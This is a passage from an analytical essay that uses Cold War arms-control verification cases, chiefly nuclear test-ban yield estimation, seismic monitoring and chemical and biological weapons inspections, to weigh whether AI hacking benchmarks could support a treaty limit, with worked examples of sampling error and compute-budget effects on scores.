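Suppose the Soviet Union sets off exactly 150 kilotons at Semipalatinsk, which the treaty allows. The magnitude is 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(150), or about 6.08. An American analyst who applies the Nevada constants calculates

Y = 10^((6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81) ≈ 465 kilotons.

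Without a correction, the Nevada formula for estimating a test's yield would make a legal test look like one at three times the limit. American seismologists had known for years that they needed a correction. In 1965 the United States had exploded 80 kilotons on an Alaskan island, and the formula had given an estimate of 300 kilotons.

The limit did not apply until April 1976, and before then the United States tested new warheads at roughly two to seven times the permitted yield. The two countries then began observing the limit without ratifying the treaty. The US Air Force soon reported Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons, and President Jimmy Carter's administration complained privately to Moscow. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel agreed to a correction, but chose one about half as large as the data suggested because it wanted to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. The government's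 constants were secret, but with the published ones, the full correction at 150 kilotons is 0.40 units of magnitude. Applying only half of it still makes a legal 150-kiloton test look like about 265 kilotons. The panel's choice made the United States less likely to miss a violation but more likely to accuse the Soviet Union falsely.

During the 1980s the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. Officials also misused the margin of error in seismic estimates, which they described as accurate to within a factor of two. This meant that 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that the Soviet Union might therefore be testing at 300 kilotons. But a 300-kiloton explosion had less than a one in 40 chance of appearing to be within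 the limit, and a country planning to cheat could not know in advance whether the estimate would be too high or too low.

The margin was also larger than it had to be. If seismologists combine several independent estimates, each accurate to within a factor K, the result is accurate to within a factor

F = e^(ln K / √n)

where n is the number of methods. Two methods with a factor of two give 1.6, and three give 1.5. The government's usual figure came from a single type of wave.

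In *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the evidence on whether Soviet tests had exceeded the 150-kiloton limit. Depending on the method, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had a best estimate above the limit. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about the same number came out above it. This is normal, because about half of the estimates for tests right at a limit will exceed it. The office concluded that the Soviet record was consistent with compliance.

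Van der Vink directed that study before he wrote about the politics with Paine, who worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group involved in test-ban research. Their judgement that officials exaggerated the problem to keep testing comes from one side of the argument. The seismology is better supported, because other researchers derived the 1992 Semipalatinsk formula, which implies a slightly larger correction than the 1988 study used.

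A simple exchange of data could have prevented much of the dispute. The original treaty required each country to give the other the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct area, so that both could work out the right constants. But this exchange would happen only after ratification. Some senators would not ratify the treaty because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields, and without ratification it did not receive the data that would have helped. The Office of Technology Assessment also noted that the treaty gave neither side a way to check the yields the other reported. For AI, this suggests comparing results on a common model before signing a limit, and making sure that both sides can check them.

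### Measuring at each other's test sites

In 1986, under an agreement between the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences, American scientists outside government set up seismic stations around the Semipalatinsk test site. Soviet engineers then set off chemical explosions of known size nearby. One station clearly recorded an explosion of just 10 tons from 255 kilometres away, while waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand were arriving.

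Soviet scientists made similar measurements in the Nevada desert in 1988. Engineers exploded a ton of explosives in each of ten holes and recorded the results with more than 150 instruments, including some the Soviet team had brought. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Scientists Call Blast Tests a Success*, the project's co-director Thomas Cochran concluded that monitoring a complete ban would be harder for the Russians than for the Americans. This is consistent with the difference in rock. The experiments showed how well waves travelled from each region, but they did not measure the yield of a nuclear test.

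The Reagan administration wanted to measure the yield of Soviet nuclear tests with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a second hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The government expected the method to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that seismology could be equally accurate once the Soviet test site had been calibrated, and would not require foreign technicians at every test.

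In the Joint Verification Experiment (JVE) of 1988, American and Soviet teams measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test site. The American explosion in Nevada had a planned yield of 140 kilotons, according to the Soviet news agency TASS. Data from distant Soviet seismic stations also gave an estimate of 140. CORRTEX, the method Washington preferred, gave 155 to 163, which appeared to show an American violation. These figures were still consistent with the planned yield, because an estimate of 163 with an uncertainty factor of 1.3 is compatible with anything from about 125 to 212 kilotons. American officials immediately accepted this kind of explanation for their own test, although they had resisted it for Soviet tests.

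The Soviet explosion gave the American government a known yield at Semipalatinsk for calibrating its seismic estimates. The Soviet government had given permission to publish the yield, but the American government would not, so outside seismologists could not use it to check the official correction. In early 1990 the administration of George H. W. Bush dropped the charge of "likely" violations and reported only that past evidence had suggested some.

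The two countries signed a new verification protocol in June 1990. For tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, each could send a team to measure the other's explosion with CORRTEX, and could record it at three agreed seismic stations in the other country. Inspectors could also examine the site of any test planned above 35 kilotons. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September, and it entered into force in December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test by then, so American teams never measured a Soviet explosion under the new rules.

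The two governments agreed on the limit sixteen years before they settled how to measure it. From April 1976, when the limit began to apply, they carried out about 500 underground tests and, as far as the seismic evidence shows, kept to it. This counts against the strong form of premise 2, in which an unsettled dispute always makes an agreement fail. The dispute's effects support a weaker form, because it soured relations and gave opponents of ratification an argument. But there were also other reasons for the delay in ratification. Carter had set the treaty aside because he wanted a complete ban, and Reagan was in no hurry to ratify it because he feared it would lead to one.

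Governments can also use technical work to delay agreements. CORRTEX requires a hole drilled next to a bomb whose location is known in advance, so it cannot detect secret tests under a complete ban. Van der Vink and Paine quote a former Pentagon official who said some of his colleagues welcomed this limitation. The longer the two sides spent on CORRTEX, the easier it was to put off demands for a complete ban. A government that opposed limits on AI could likewise delay them by agreeing to years of talks about test methods.

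### Practising without a treaty

The most lasting technical work began after a meeting of experts in Geneva in July 1973 convinced two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, that occasional conferences would not produce a monitoring system. Console (2025) recounts in *The GSE Story* that they wanted a permanent group with a political mandate and a steady programme of work. The multilateral disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE) on 22 July 1976.

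The conference asked the group to specify an international system for detecting and identifying seismic events, including its stations, communication links and data-processing centres. The mandate was narrow enough for countries to take part without first agreeing to a ban. Experts from 21 member states of the conference attended at least one of the first four sessions, and six other countries joined by invitation. The Soviet Union missed the first session but soon took part, and a Chinese expert was attending by 1986. The group chose its own chair and generally met in Geneva twice a year. Much of the work took place at national institutes between meetings.

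Its first design called for analysts at each station to read their own seismograms and send just a few numbers for every signal, such as arrival time and strength. They would send the full recording only when another country asked for it. This suited the technology of the 1970s, when stations communicated by telex at 80 bits a second.

The group tested the system in 1984, mainly by sending the numerical summaries over the communication network of the world's weather services. The summaries were quick to send, but an analyst elsewhere could not re-examine a doubtful signal without the recording. In 1986 the Soviet Union proposed that countries exchange full recordings, a considerable change after it had resisted foreign access to its territory for much of the earlier negotiations.

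The second test, in 1991, added full recordings and faster links. Up to four experimental centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the data. The participants found that better technology did not necessarily improve the seismology. They still lacked a well-calibrated network, with good information about how fast seismic waves travel and weaken in each region. The group then redesigned the system around a single international data centre and a network of stations chosen for the purpose, which would send recordings continuously.

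Full-scale operation of this design began in January 1995. A year later, 45 countries were supplying data from 42 primary and 85 auxiliary stations. Frode Ringdal, the group's scientific secretary, reviewed the first year in *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996). The single centre could handle the expected volume of data, and in regions with enough stations the network detected and located events about as well as theory had predicted. He also listed a good many faults:

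- Station coverage was uneven, so many of the conclusions rested on selected regions.
- Some communication links were inadequate, and important equipment needed backups to reach the required reliability of 99%.
- The group still had to develop and test ways to prove that data were authentic.
- Recruiting countries had been harder and much slower than expected.
- Locating events to within 1,000 square kilometres on every continent would require considerably more calibration.

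Most of these faults would have been hard to find in a written plan, and the 1958 network had looked convincing partly because nobody had to run it.

### What the 1996 treaty took over

Formal negotiations on a complete ban began in Geneva in January 1994, and the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. The treaty's seismic network closely follows the GSE's design. The group had tested a system with about 50 primary stations, 100 to 150 auxiliary stations, one international data centre and a national centre in each participating country. The treaty provides for 50 primary stations, 120 auxiliary stations and one international data centre. Most of the proposed primary stations were taking part in the 1995 test. The negotiators also used the seismic network as the model for three others, which detect radioactive particles,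 sound in the oceans and very low-pitched sound in the air.

The experts did not settle the political questions. According to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history of Norway's seismic institute by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, the treaty leaves member states to judge whether somebody has broken it. The technical staff supply the data. An inspection requires votes from at least 30 of the executive council's 51 members. Diplomats had to work out this rule themselves, and it finally answered the question that the experts had left open in 1958.

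This is the best evidence for premise 3. The GSE worked for 18 years before the final negotiations started, including a period when the American government opposed a complete ban. Its work stayed useful because the group kept updating it; the 1978 design relied on telex and would have been outdated by 1994. Most of the detailed accounts of the group come from its members, including Console and Ringdal, and they may overstate its influence. But anyone can compare the group's design with the treaty and see a clear resemblance.

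It is harder to show that the GSE made the treaty more likely. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had held separate talks on a complete ban from 1977 to 1980. Ringdal (1987) records that the talks made significant progress on many critical issues before they were suspended, even though the GSE had barely begun its work. In 1982 the American seismologists Lynn Sykes and Jack Evernden argued in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* that the remaining issues were political. The opportunity for a treaty came only after the Cold War, when Moscow stopped testing and the US Congress imposed a moratorium in 1992. The GSE did not cause these events, but its work let diplomats begin with a system that was about to go into full operation, which probably saved them years. Whether AI allows time for such long preparation is a separate question.

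The treaty is still not in force. All 44 countries on a fixed list must ratify it first, and the United States and China are among those that have signed but not ratified. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. Pierce Corden, a former American arms-control official, notes that verification was only one of the issues in seeking Senate approval. Another was whether American weapons would remain reliable without tests, which seismic monitoring could not determine.

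The monitoring system works even though the treaty is not yet in force. The third GSE test continued until February 2000, and its data centre then handed over its work and software to a permanent one in Vienna. By late 2021 the treaty's preparatory organisation had certified 303 of the planned 337 monitoring stations and laboratories. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, and the organisation quickly reported them to the countries that had signed the treaty. But it has no right to send inspectors to a test site until the treaty enters into force.

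## Arms-control cases that ran in a different order

In the later test-ban talks, experts designed and tried out a monitoring system before diplomats wrote it into a treaty. In some other arms-control efforts, governments signed an agreement first and worked out the measurements afterwards. In others, experts finished a method that no treaty ever used. Six cases from the Cold War and the decade after it could count against the idea that technical agreement has to come first.

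### Studies that no treaty used

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but gives its members no procedure for verifying compliance. In September 1991 many members wanted to negotiate one. According to *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004), the United States blocked the talks because it thought no international body could verify the ban. As a compromise, it accepted a group of scientific experts, known as VEREX.

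VEREX met in Geneva four times between March 1992 and September 1993, with a mandate limited to scientific and technical questions. The experts listed 21 possible measures, ranging from satellite surveillance to interviews with laboratory staff, and judged each by six criteria, including how well it could distinguish permitted from prohibited work and whether it would expose commercial secrets. The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) records that all the delegations agreed that no single measure could show whether a country was complying, but that some would strengthen the convention.

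VEREX agreed on a list of possible measures but didn't recommend any particular combination of inspections and declarations. The Geneva experts of 1958 had at least specified how many control posts to build. Many of the VEREX measures also depended on an agreed list of dangerous organisms, which the VEREX experts found difficult to draw up. Ward calls the results vague and inconclusive, and thinks VEREX was mainly a placeholder for supporters of a treaty while they waited for American policy to change.

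The policy changed after Bill Clinton's election in 1992. His administration also doubted that the ban could be fully verified, but it thought more openness would help deter cheating. In September 1994 the members agreed to negotiate a binding protocol. The negotiators' mandate, quoted in Dando and Whitby (2025), included considering, where appropriate, the measures VEREX had evaluated.

The delegations wanted incompatible things from the protocol. Western countries wanted declarations and visits to declared sites. Russia wanted exact definitions and threshold quantities for germs and toxins. Other members would presume that a facility holding less than the threshold was complying. Ward suspects that Russia hoped to use these thresholds to shield an illegal weapons programme. China, Iran, India and Pakistan wanted to replace national export controls on biological equipment with weaker common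 rules.

Both demands could have counterparts in AI. If the limit were 60%, a developer whose model scored 59% might cite that score as proof of safety. Chinese officials could also refuse technical cooperation unless the United States eased its chip restrictions.

On 25 July 2001, after 23 negotiating sessions, the American ambassador rejected the 218-page draft protocol on biological weapons and ruled out any amended version. Donald Mahley (2001), in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, argued that thousands or even tens of thousands of American facilities could be relevant to the ban, and that their number and locations kept changing. He said chemical weapons were easier to monitor because a limited number of plants make the main ingredients and need recognisable equipment to handle toxic and corrosive substances.

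Mahley also feared that visits would expose biodefence work and commercial secrets. VEREX had heard some evidence against this from two practice inspections, one held by Britain at a pharmaceutical pilot plant and the other by the Netherlands and Canada at a large vaccine factory. All three countries reported that the inspectors' access had not compromised commercial secrets. These trials, both with willing hosts, evidently did not persuade Washington.

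Ward thinks the talks would have failed even without the American rejection, because other countries were withholding consent until they got what they wanted. His account is sympathetic to the American position, but Daley also lists disputes over export controls, biodefence and commercial confidentiality among the causes. The members have still not settled the matter, and the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists compliance and verification among the subjects for new measures, 32 years after VEREX finished.

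The Trilateral Initiative got much further technically. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began to study how the agency's inspectors could confirm that material from surplus nuclear weapons stayed out of weapons for good. The inspectors had to do this without learning how either country designed its weapons, which an ordinary measurement of the material could reveal. The experts therefore designed a closed measuring system. Detectors inside it record gamma rays and neutrons from a sealed container, and the inspectors see only a green or red light in answer to each of three questions:

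- Does the container hold plutonium?
- Is the plutonium weapons-grade, with at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240?
- Is there more of it than an agreed minimum?

In September 2001 the American energy secretary and the Russian atomic energy minister met the head of the IAEA to review progress (IAEA 2001). A year later the two governments declared the study complete and let it end. The joint working group had reported that no technical problem would prevent the agency from doing the inspections. In *The Trilateral Initiative*, Thomas Shea, who ran the agency's office for the project, blames the new administrations of George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin. He says they halted the work when the two countries were close to agreeing on a model legal text. A 2014 conference paper, also titled *The Trilateral Initiative*, counts 98 joint events in six years.

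The method was less complete than the final report implied. Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, notes that the experts had developed it only for plutonium, although the initiative also covered uranium. The parties had not agreed on the cost, on when material counted as irreversibly removed from weapons use, or on how to make the equipment trustworthy to everyone. If the agency supplied the equipment, the host country would want to examine it by secret methods, and the agency could not then be sure that nobody had tampered with it. The parties agreed they would have to design, build and test the equipment together, but the initiative ended before they could.

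American and Russian laboratories continued the work without the agency and demonstrated a working prototype in 2009. Mayhew concludes that technical work should continue whatever the political climate, because a political opening may close before the experts are ready. He also thinks that calling the project a feasibility study made it too easy to abandon. Neither country had promised to submit any particular amount of plutonium, and an exchange of best practices on AI testing would have the same weakness.

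### When politics came first

SALT I, the first American–Soviet agreement to limit long-range nuclear missiles, needed almost no shared method. Negotiations began in Helsinki in November 1969, and Nixon and Brezhnev signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1972. It froze the number of missile launchers on each side for five years. Each government could count the other's silos in its own satellite photographs, so the agreement only had to forbid deliberate concealment and interference with the satellites. The Soviet government did not have to supply official figures for its own missiles, and first did so in the SALT II treaty of 1979.

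SALT I froze the number of missile launchers as a proxy for the size of each arsenal. Satellites could show a silo but not how many warheads its missile carried, and the agreement did not limit warheads. Both countries fitted missiles with several warheads each, so their arsenals grew while they respected the freeze.

SALT I also left a definition unsettled. It restricted "heavy" missiles, but the two delegations could not agree on how large a heavy missile was, so the Americans issued a statement of their own view. The Soviet Union then deployed a missile, known in the West as the SS-19, that was considerably larger than the one it replaced. Moscow had never accepted the American definition, so it was not clearly breaking the agreement, but American critics treated the missile as evidence of bad faith. SALT II settled the definition by making the SS-19 the upper limit for a light missile.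 The two countries had reached an agreement in 1972 despite the disputed definition, but the dispute made the next agreement harder to defend in Washington.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 required far more intrusive verification. The treaty eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors visited bases at short notice, watched crews destroy the missiles, and stayed for years outside one missile factory in each country. For most of the Cold War, the Soviet government had treated demands for such access as a cover for spying.

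The change came from Soviet policy, not from new instruments that made inspections less intrusive. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, and in September 1986 the Soviet Union accepted inspections of military exercises under a European agreement. When it later accepted wide access for the INF Treaty, American officials began to worry about Soviet inspectors in their own factories and dropped their demand to inspect any site at any time. Some of the earlier American demands had evidently been easy to make because nobody expected the Soviet Union to agree.

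Much of the practical work came after the signing. The United States set up its inspection agency in January 1988, and the X-ray machine for checking large containers leaving the Soviet factory came into use only in 1990. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles.

The INF Treaty is strong evidence that governments can agree first and settle the methods later, but it had the advantage of being a complete ban, unlike the hypothetical AI clause. A single hidden missile would have been a violation, so nobody had to calculate a margin of error.

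### Counting soldiers in Central Europe

The talks on troop cuts in Central Europe best support the idea that a measurement dispute can block an agreement. NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact opened them in Vienna on 30 October 1973. NATO proposed that each side reduce its ground forces in the region to about 700,000. The Warsaw Pact accepted equal ceilings in June 1978, but only if NATO accepted the Pact's figures for its own troops.

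Those figures put Eastern ground forces at 805,000 at the start of 1976, more than 150,000 below Western estimates. According to Brady's *Negotiating European Security* (1981), the Warsaw Pact would have had to withdraw 105,000 soldiers to reach the ceiling by its own count, and more than 260,000 by the Western count. When both sides updated their figures in 1980, the gap was as large as before.

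The two sides may have been following different counting rules. NATO counted everyone in an army uniform, whereas the Warsaw Pact counted everyone who did a job that ground forces normally do. If uniformed soldiers were building railways, for example, NATO would include them and the Warsaw Pact might not. NATO proposed comparing figures division by division to find the source of the gap. The Warsaw Pact refused because it suspected NATO wanted to learn how the Pact's armies were organised. American and Chinese laboratories could reach a similar impasse over secret test logs.

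But agreed numbers probably would not have produced a treaty in the 1970s. According to Brady, neither side entered the talks with a clear strategy for reaching an agreement. The Nixon administration wanted an argument against senators pressing it to bring American soldiers home. The Soviet Union took part in exchange for Western attendance at a separate conference on European security, and it also wanted to restrict the West German army. Christoph Bluth, who studied archives that became available later, writes that the Eastern side sought to keep its military advantages while constraining West Germany.

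Even if the two sides had agreed on the starting numbers, compliance would still have been hard to check. According to the CIA's *Intelligence and the MBFR Talks*, Western intelligence had limited ability to detect Eastern cheating and, more importantly, to prove it.

Moscow eventually changed its policy on publishing figures. In July 1988 the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, told his allies that any published figures had to be exact because NATO already knew the real ones to within about 10,000 soldiers and 1,000 tanks. The Warsaw Pact's *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting* (1988) records his warning that NATO would otherwise publicly accuse them of lying. If he was right about NATO's knowledge, better instruments would have done little to close the gap of 150,000. His remarks do not show how much of that gap came from different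 counting rules rather than false figures.

The Warsaw Pact published detailed figures on its forces for the first time in January 1989 and said they showed "rough parity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data* reported that Western officials welcomed the figures but still wanted to know how the Pact defined its terms. The Vienna talks ended the next month without an agreement, after more than fifteen years.

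New talks opened in March 1989 and led to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in November 1990. They succeeded partly because negotiators counted different things. The Heritage Foundation's *A U.S. Agenda for the Conventional Forces Reduction Talks* (1989) describes the aim as equal ceilings on tanks, artillery, armoured troop carriers, aircraft, helicopters "and perhaps manpower". The final treaty left soldiers out. The negotiators still needed definitions, which they wrote during the talks. A battle tank, for instance, had to weigh at least 16.5 tonnes and carry a gun of at least 75 millimetres.

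This is evidence against the need to settle definitions years in advance, since negotiators who wanted a treaty finished one in 20 months. But they could build on earlier troop talks. NATO had proposed information exchanges and inspections in those talks in 1979, and the 1990 treaty used both. Both sides had probably also learned from the talks which questions about numbers would cause trouble.

### Practice inspections at chemical plants

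The Chemical Weapons Convention followed an order closer to the one that supporters of early AI testing hope for. The United States proposed short-notice inspections in 1984, during negotiations in Geneva, and the Soviet Union accepted mandatory inspections in August 1987. From 1988, several governments rehearsed the draft procedures at their own chemical plants, in exercises called national trial inspections, and reported the results to the Geneva conference. Britain also practised surprise inspections at its own military sites.

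The rehearsals gave officials experience with what the convention calls managed access. A host can cover papers, shroud equipment or limit inspectors to a sample of rooms that they choose, but it must then show in other ways that it is not hiding chemical weapons. The convention opened for signature in January 1993, with rules for managed access in its verification annex, and entered into force in 1997.

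These trials could show whether a procedure was workable and how long it took. They were much less useful for testing whether it would withstand deception or spying, because most inspectors and hosts worked for the same government. Similarly, if CAISI and a Chinese laboratory each tried out an AI test protocol at home, they would probably find unclear instructions and software faults, but not learn whether one side could mislead the other.

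The order of events also makes it hard to credit the trials with bringing about the treaty, because negotiations began and the Soviet Union made its main concession on inspections before the trials took place. The trials more likely helped governments turn a political decision into rules that were workable for factories and military bases.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Technical agreement | Political agreement | Which came first | Outcome |
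|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test bans, 1958–96 | Network designs of 1958 and 1995; yield measurement in 1990 | Treaties of 1963, 1974 and 1996 | Varied by treaty | Two treaties in force; complete ban signed but not in force |
| SALT I, 1969–72 | Little needed, because each side had satellites | Freeze on launchers, 1972 | Political | Both sides kept to the freeze but added warheads |
| Central European troop talks, 1973–89 | None on Eastern numbers | Equal ceilings in principle, 1978 | Political, but only in principle | No treaty; the next talks counted weapons |
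| INF Treaty, 1987 | Inspection rules in 1987; some equipment later | Soviet acceptance of inspections, 1986–87 | Political | Almost 2,700 missiles destroyed; treaty ended in 2019 |
| Chemical weapons, 1984–93 | Trial inspections from 1988 | Soviet acceptance of inspections, 1987; convention, 1993 | Political shift, then trials, then treaty | In force since 1997 |
| Biological weapons, 1991–2001 | List of 21 measures, 1993 | Mandate to negotiate, 1994 | Technical | No protocol |
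| Trilateral Initiative, 1996–2002 | Method for plutonium | None on using it | Technical | Never used for inspections |

In the two cases where technical agreement clearly came first, the experts' work never went into use. This shouldn't be read as a failure rate, because the cases were chosen to challenge the claim that technical work leads to treaties. Advocates of early technical work have the opposite bias when they cite the Group of Scientific Experts, which people remember because a treaty used its design. A fair estimate would also need to include little-known expert groups and subjects on which governments neither studied verification nor signed anything, but nobody has a complete list of either.

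Technical work may also result from political will instead of creating it. A government that wants a treaty has a reason to pay for trials, so trials and treaties tend to occur together even if the trials change nobody's mind. The chemical inspections fit this explanation fairly well, but VEREX began because the United States did not want to negotiate. An announcement that two governments will compare their AI tests is therefore only weak evidence that they are preparing for limits.

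The terms of the exchange might be more informative. VEREX's mandate allowed a majority of the convention's members to call a conference to examine its report. They did, and the conference opened negotiations within a year of the report, although this also required a new American president. The Trilateral Initiative had no such provision. When its study ended, the two governments said their experts would discuss future cooperation, but Mayhew found no sign that the three parties ever met to do so. If the American and Chinese governments set a date by which senior officials must consider the results of a joint AI test, the work would at least be harder to drop quietly.

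Groundwork that doesn't make a treaty more likely can still be valuable if it saves time once governments want one. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that research, pilot programmes and attempts to defeat the technology will determine whether governments find "a few nascent options or many tried-and-tested technologies" when they consider verification. They add that a severe shock can lead rivals to cooperate quickly, as the Cuban missile crisis did. A government that began its technical work only after such a shock might miss the chance to cooperate, which also worries Mayhew.

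The treaties of 1987 and 1990 show that determined governments can work out many of the details in a year or two. But those negotiators were counting missiles and tanks, which change slowly. The international network took nearly two years after its first joint AI exercise to complete a common guide, even though its members are friendly governments. The United States and China would probably need at least as long to agree on a hacking test, so starting early could save meaningful time.

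Premise 2, on measurement disputes, holds only in a narrower form. Such a dispute can block an agreement when the parties have chosen to limit something that one side cannot count for itself and the disputed amount changes what each must give up. Governments can get around such a dispute by limiting something else, as they did in 1990, or by banning the thing altogether. Hacking scores for private models are like Eastern troop numbers because outsiders depend on the other side's figures. Large data centres are more like missile silos, at least in that outsiders can check their existence and size for themselves.

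The best-supported part of premise 3 is that experts can reach technical agreement before governments reach political agreement. Whether the technical agreement lasts depends on what it covers and whether anyone maintains it. VEREX produced a list that negotiators could consult but not implement, while the plutonium prototype survived because laboratories kept working on it after their governments had lost interest. None of the six cases shows that finished technical work persuaded a reluctant government to accept a limit.

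## Whether AI tests are good enough to carry a treaty limit

Experts can agree on a measurement before their governments agree on a limit, but the measurement has to be good enough for governments to act on. Premise 4 is that AI tests can meet this standard by giving both countries nearly the same result.

Suppose the invented clause sets the limit at a 50% pass rate on 200 hacking tasks. The figures in this example are invented too. An American laboratory gives a model one attempt at each task, and it passes 92 of them, or 46%. The standard error is

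√(0.46 × 0.54 / 200) ≈ 0.035

so the 95% interval is 46% plus or minus about 7 points, or 39% to 53%. The limit falls inside that range, and the laboratory can't tell which side of it the model is on.

A Chinese laboratory then runs the same 200 tasks but allows ten times the computing budget. The model passes 116 tasks, or 58%. The interval is now 51% to 65%, entirely above the limit, so the laboratory concludes that releasing the weights would break the agreement.

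More tasks would reduce the sampling error. With 2,000 tasks and the same pass rates, the American laboratory would report 44% to 48% and the Chinese laboratory 56% to 60%. The 12-point gap between their pass rates would remain because it comes from their protocols, and only an agreement on the computing budget can remove it.

Testers also need more tasks as a model's pass rate gets closer to the limit. They need about 600 tasks to distinguish a pass rate of 46% from 50%, and about 9,600 to distinguish 49% from 50%. A developer that wants to release a model has a strong incentive to aim for just under the limit, so close cases would probably be common.

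### How much the set-up changes a score

Some real tests have produced gaps larger than 12 points. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, tests models with two kinds of supporting software. The standard version is the same for every model and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted version uses the developer's own tools, which for OpenAI's models preserve hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

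| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI, November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google, October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, November 2026) | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The GPT-6 Astra figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and most of the others come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The higher score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not label the set-up. The set-up was presumably the adapted one.

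The set-up also changes which model ranks first. A limit of 75% on the standard set-up would cover Anthropic's model but not OpenAI's, although OpenAI's scores higher on the adapted set-up. A negotiator who knew this could choose a set-up that favoured particular companies without naming them.

The effect of one setting can also depend on another. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model works through a problem before acting. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard set-up, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% on the adapted one. Because a setting that hardly matters with one set of tools may greatly change the result with another, negotiators can't measure each setting's effect once, drop the unimportant ones and bargain over the rest.

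Companies prefer the set-up that suits them. In July 2026 OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, and it advertised the 99.9% figure in *GPT-6 Astra* when it launched that model. Under a treaty limit, OpenAI would have a reason to quote the 62.7% instead. The higher figure is the relevant one for a limit on releasing weights.

ARC-AGI-3 measures puzzle-solving, so its scores don't directly measure hacking ability. But computing budgets also have large effects on the results of hacking tests. UK AISI estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts the horizon of the best models at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. No model UK AISI tested could finish its simulated attack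 on a company network with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Success rates on UK AISI's hacking tasks rise by about the same number of points each time testers double the budget, according to UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. If the invented model followed that pattern, gaining 12 points from a tenfold budget, it would reach 50% at

10^(4/12) ≈ 2.2

times the American budget. Two laboratories could easily differ by that much without either of them thinking its budget unreasonable.

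*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect across several subjects. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of about 12 points, the same as in the invented example. The gain varied widely between models, and the test used only 12 of the problems, so each problem was worth 8 points. On a medical test, a budget more than 600 times larger added only 0.3 points. But on short hacking tasks, all ten models examined were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens, so their reported scores are minimums, and nobody knows how much higher they would go with a larger budget.

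They also found that on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, a larger budget added about 15 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 8 points when it didn't. A protocol for hacking tests should probably allow such feedback, because a real attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked.

Some evidence suggests that budgets matter less. In the international network's tests of agents, doubling the budget hardly helped. One model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, and *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) suggests that it was using up tokens without getting closer to a solution. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised attack scores unevenly and did not meaningfully improve scores on a set of defensive tasks. These results are compatible with UK AISI's, which show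 that newer models make better use of a large budget than older ones. A budget that was more than enough for last year's models may therefore be too small for this year's.

Elicitation covers more than computing. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, showed in 2024 that better elicitation changed results on certain tasks much more than switching to a newer version of the model did. If that still holds for hacking, the skill of the two countries' testers could matter more than which model they test.

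### Ageing tests and leaked questions

A protocol could fix all these settings and still be out of date within months. When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in late March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 games that explained why OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 still scored under 1%. The best score on the standard set-up reached 62.7% by early September and 81.2% by November. ARC Prize is already preparing a successor for early 2027.

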